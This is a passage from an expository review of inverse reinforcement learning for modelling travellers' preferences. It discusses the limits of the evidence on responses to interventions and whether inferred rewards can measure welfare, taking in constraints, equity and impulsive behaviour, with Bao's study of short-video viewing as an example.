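Tran and colleagues advise researchers to recompute travel times and crowding whenever they forecast a policy's effects, and to report how close the result is to an equilibrium. The same applies outside transport. For example, if school subsidies covered a whole country, fewer children would look for work, and the wages of those who did might rise.

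### Where the evidence on mobility is strong and thin

In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues find the clearest evidence for using these methods to plan on very large networks, learn rewards that depend on context, fill gaps in recorded trips, and generate daily schedules. They find much less evidence about responses to actual interventions, congestion, transfer between road networks, and the difference between what people prefer and what they can do.

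They list twelve representative studies and credit none with correctly forecasting the response to a real toll, closure or new service. The one on congestion, by Wang and colleagues in 2025, used simulated travellers with memories in a simplified route-choice game. These travellers reproduced some of the ways people switch routes from day to day, but there was little comparison with real roads. A 2026 study by Vo and colleagues combined surveys and fare cards from two cities and checked its estimates of passenger flows against separate data. Accurate total flows are useful to a planner, but many different sets of individual preferences could produce them.

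The Shenzhen forecast provides some of the missing evidence on interventions, but it covers only one city and holds crowding fixed. For tolls and road closures, the evidence for IRL still comes mainly from predictions of routes under existing conditions.

### From preferences to welfare

If a model passes all these tests and correctly predicts how people will respond to a toll, a planner may want to use the same reward function to decide whether the toll is good for those people.

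The main argument for doing so is that people usually know more about their own lives than a planner does. A driver who pays $4 to save ten minutes may be late for a job interview, and gives up whatever else the $4 could buy. Using people's choices also stops planners from substituting their own tastes. An economist can express the result in money by dividing a change in the value function by the weight on a dollar. For example, closing South Street reduced the value of a trip by 0.41. If a dollar has a weight of 0.30, each driver would need about $1.35 per trip to be as well off as before. This assumes that the randomness in the model reflects real day-to-day differences in what suits the driver.

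Critics object that people can only choose from the options they have. In Shenzhen, Wu and colleagues found that passengers going from Baoan, where housing is cheap, to the factories of Xili gave particular weight to fares and to the time left before work, which the researchers attribute to low incomes and fixed working hours. Passengers from Meicun, an expensive area, gave more weight to travel time and less to fares. The factory workers may dislike long journeys just as much but be less able to pay for shorter ones.

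This affects which projects look worthwhile. Suppose one new line would save 1,000 low-income passengers 10 minutes each, and another would save 300 high-income passengers 10 minutes each. If the first group would pay 10 cents to save a minute and the second 50 cents, the benefits are $1,000 and $1,500, so the second line looks better. A planner could instead value everyone's minutes equally. The first line would then look better, because it saves 10,000 minutes and the second saves 3,000. Planners can't tell from people's choices which calculation is fairer.

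Other constraints are easier to handle. An analyst who models the factories' starting times as a constraint, instead of treating punctuality as a taste, can use the same reward function to estimate how much workers would gain from flexible hours.

Habit and impulse raise a different problem, because people may keep doing something that brings them little benefit. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes some content on online platforms as "moreish", meaning that people keep consuming it without thinking about whether it is worthwhile. Time spent can be misleading even without this effect, if the most valuable content is short. A two-minute video on fixing a tap may be more useful than three hours of mediocre television. Similarly, a long stay recorded by a phone does not show that the person valued the visit highly.

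Researchers can sometimes measure impulse by comparing what people do with what they planned. Renjie Bao of Princeton, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), studied an American platform for dramas with one-minute episodes. Bao inferred viewers' plans from how much credit they bought, and found that paying viewers watched 82.1 per cent more than they had intended. Some of the difference could have causes other than impulse. For example, viewers might buy a little credit to try a drama and then enjoy it more than they expected.

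In Bao's model, viewers are tempted by about the next 11 minutes of viewing. Each episode lasts only a minute, so viewers are tempted every time they decide whether to continue. In simulations, selling episodes in larger units, setting default limits and adding breaks all improved viewers' long-run welfare. Under a standard model, the extra viewing would count as evidence that people wanted it, and these restrictions could look harmful.

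This is also the best reply to the objection from error. An analyst who can model a mistake or a temptation can separate it from the preference and estimate how much people would gain by avoiding it. But Rawat and Rust note that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational. The analyst also has to decide which behaviour reflects a person's real interests. Bao's welfare calculation puts the viewer's long-run interests ahead of the temptation to watch another episode. Many people would share that judgement, but viewing records alone cannot justify it.

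Such judgements are still needed when forecasts are accurate. Suppose a driver stays on the highway because she does not know about a faster tunnel, but a model represents her choice as dislike of the tunnel. The model may correctly predict that she will stay on the highway after a toll increase, but it would also imply that telling her about the tunnel does her no good.
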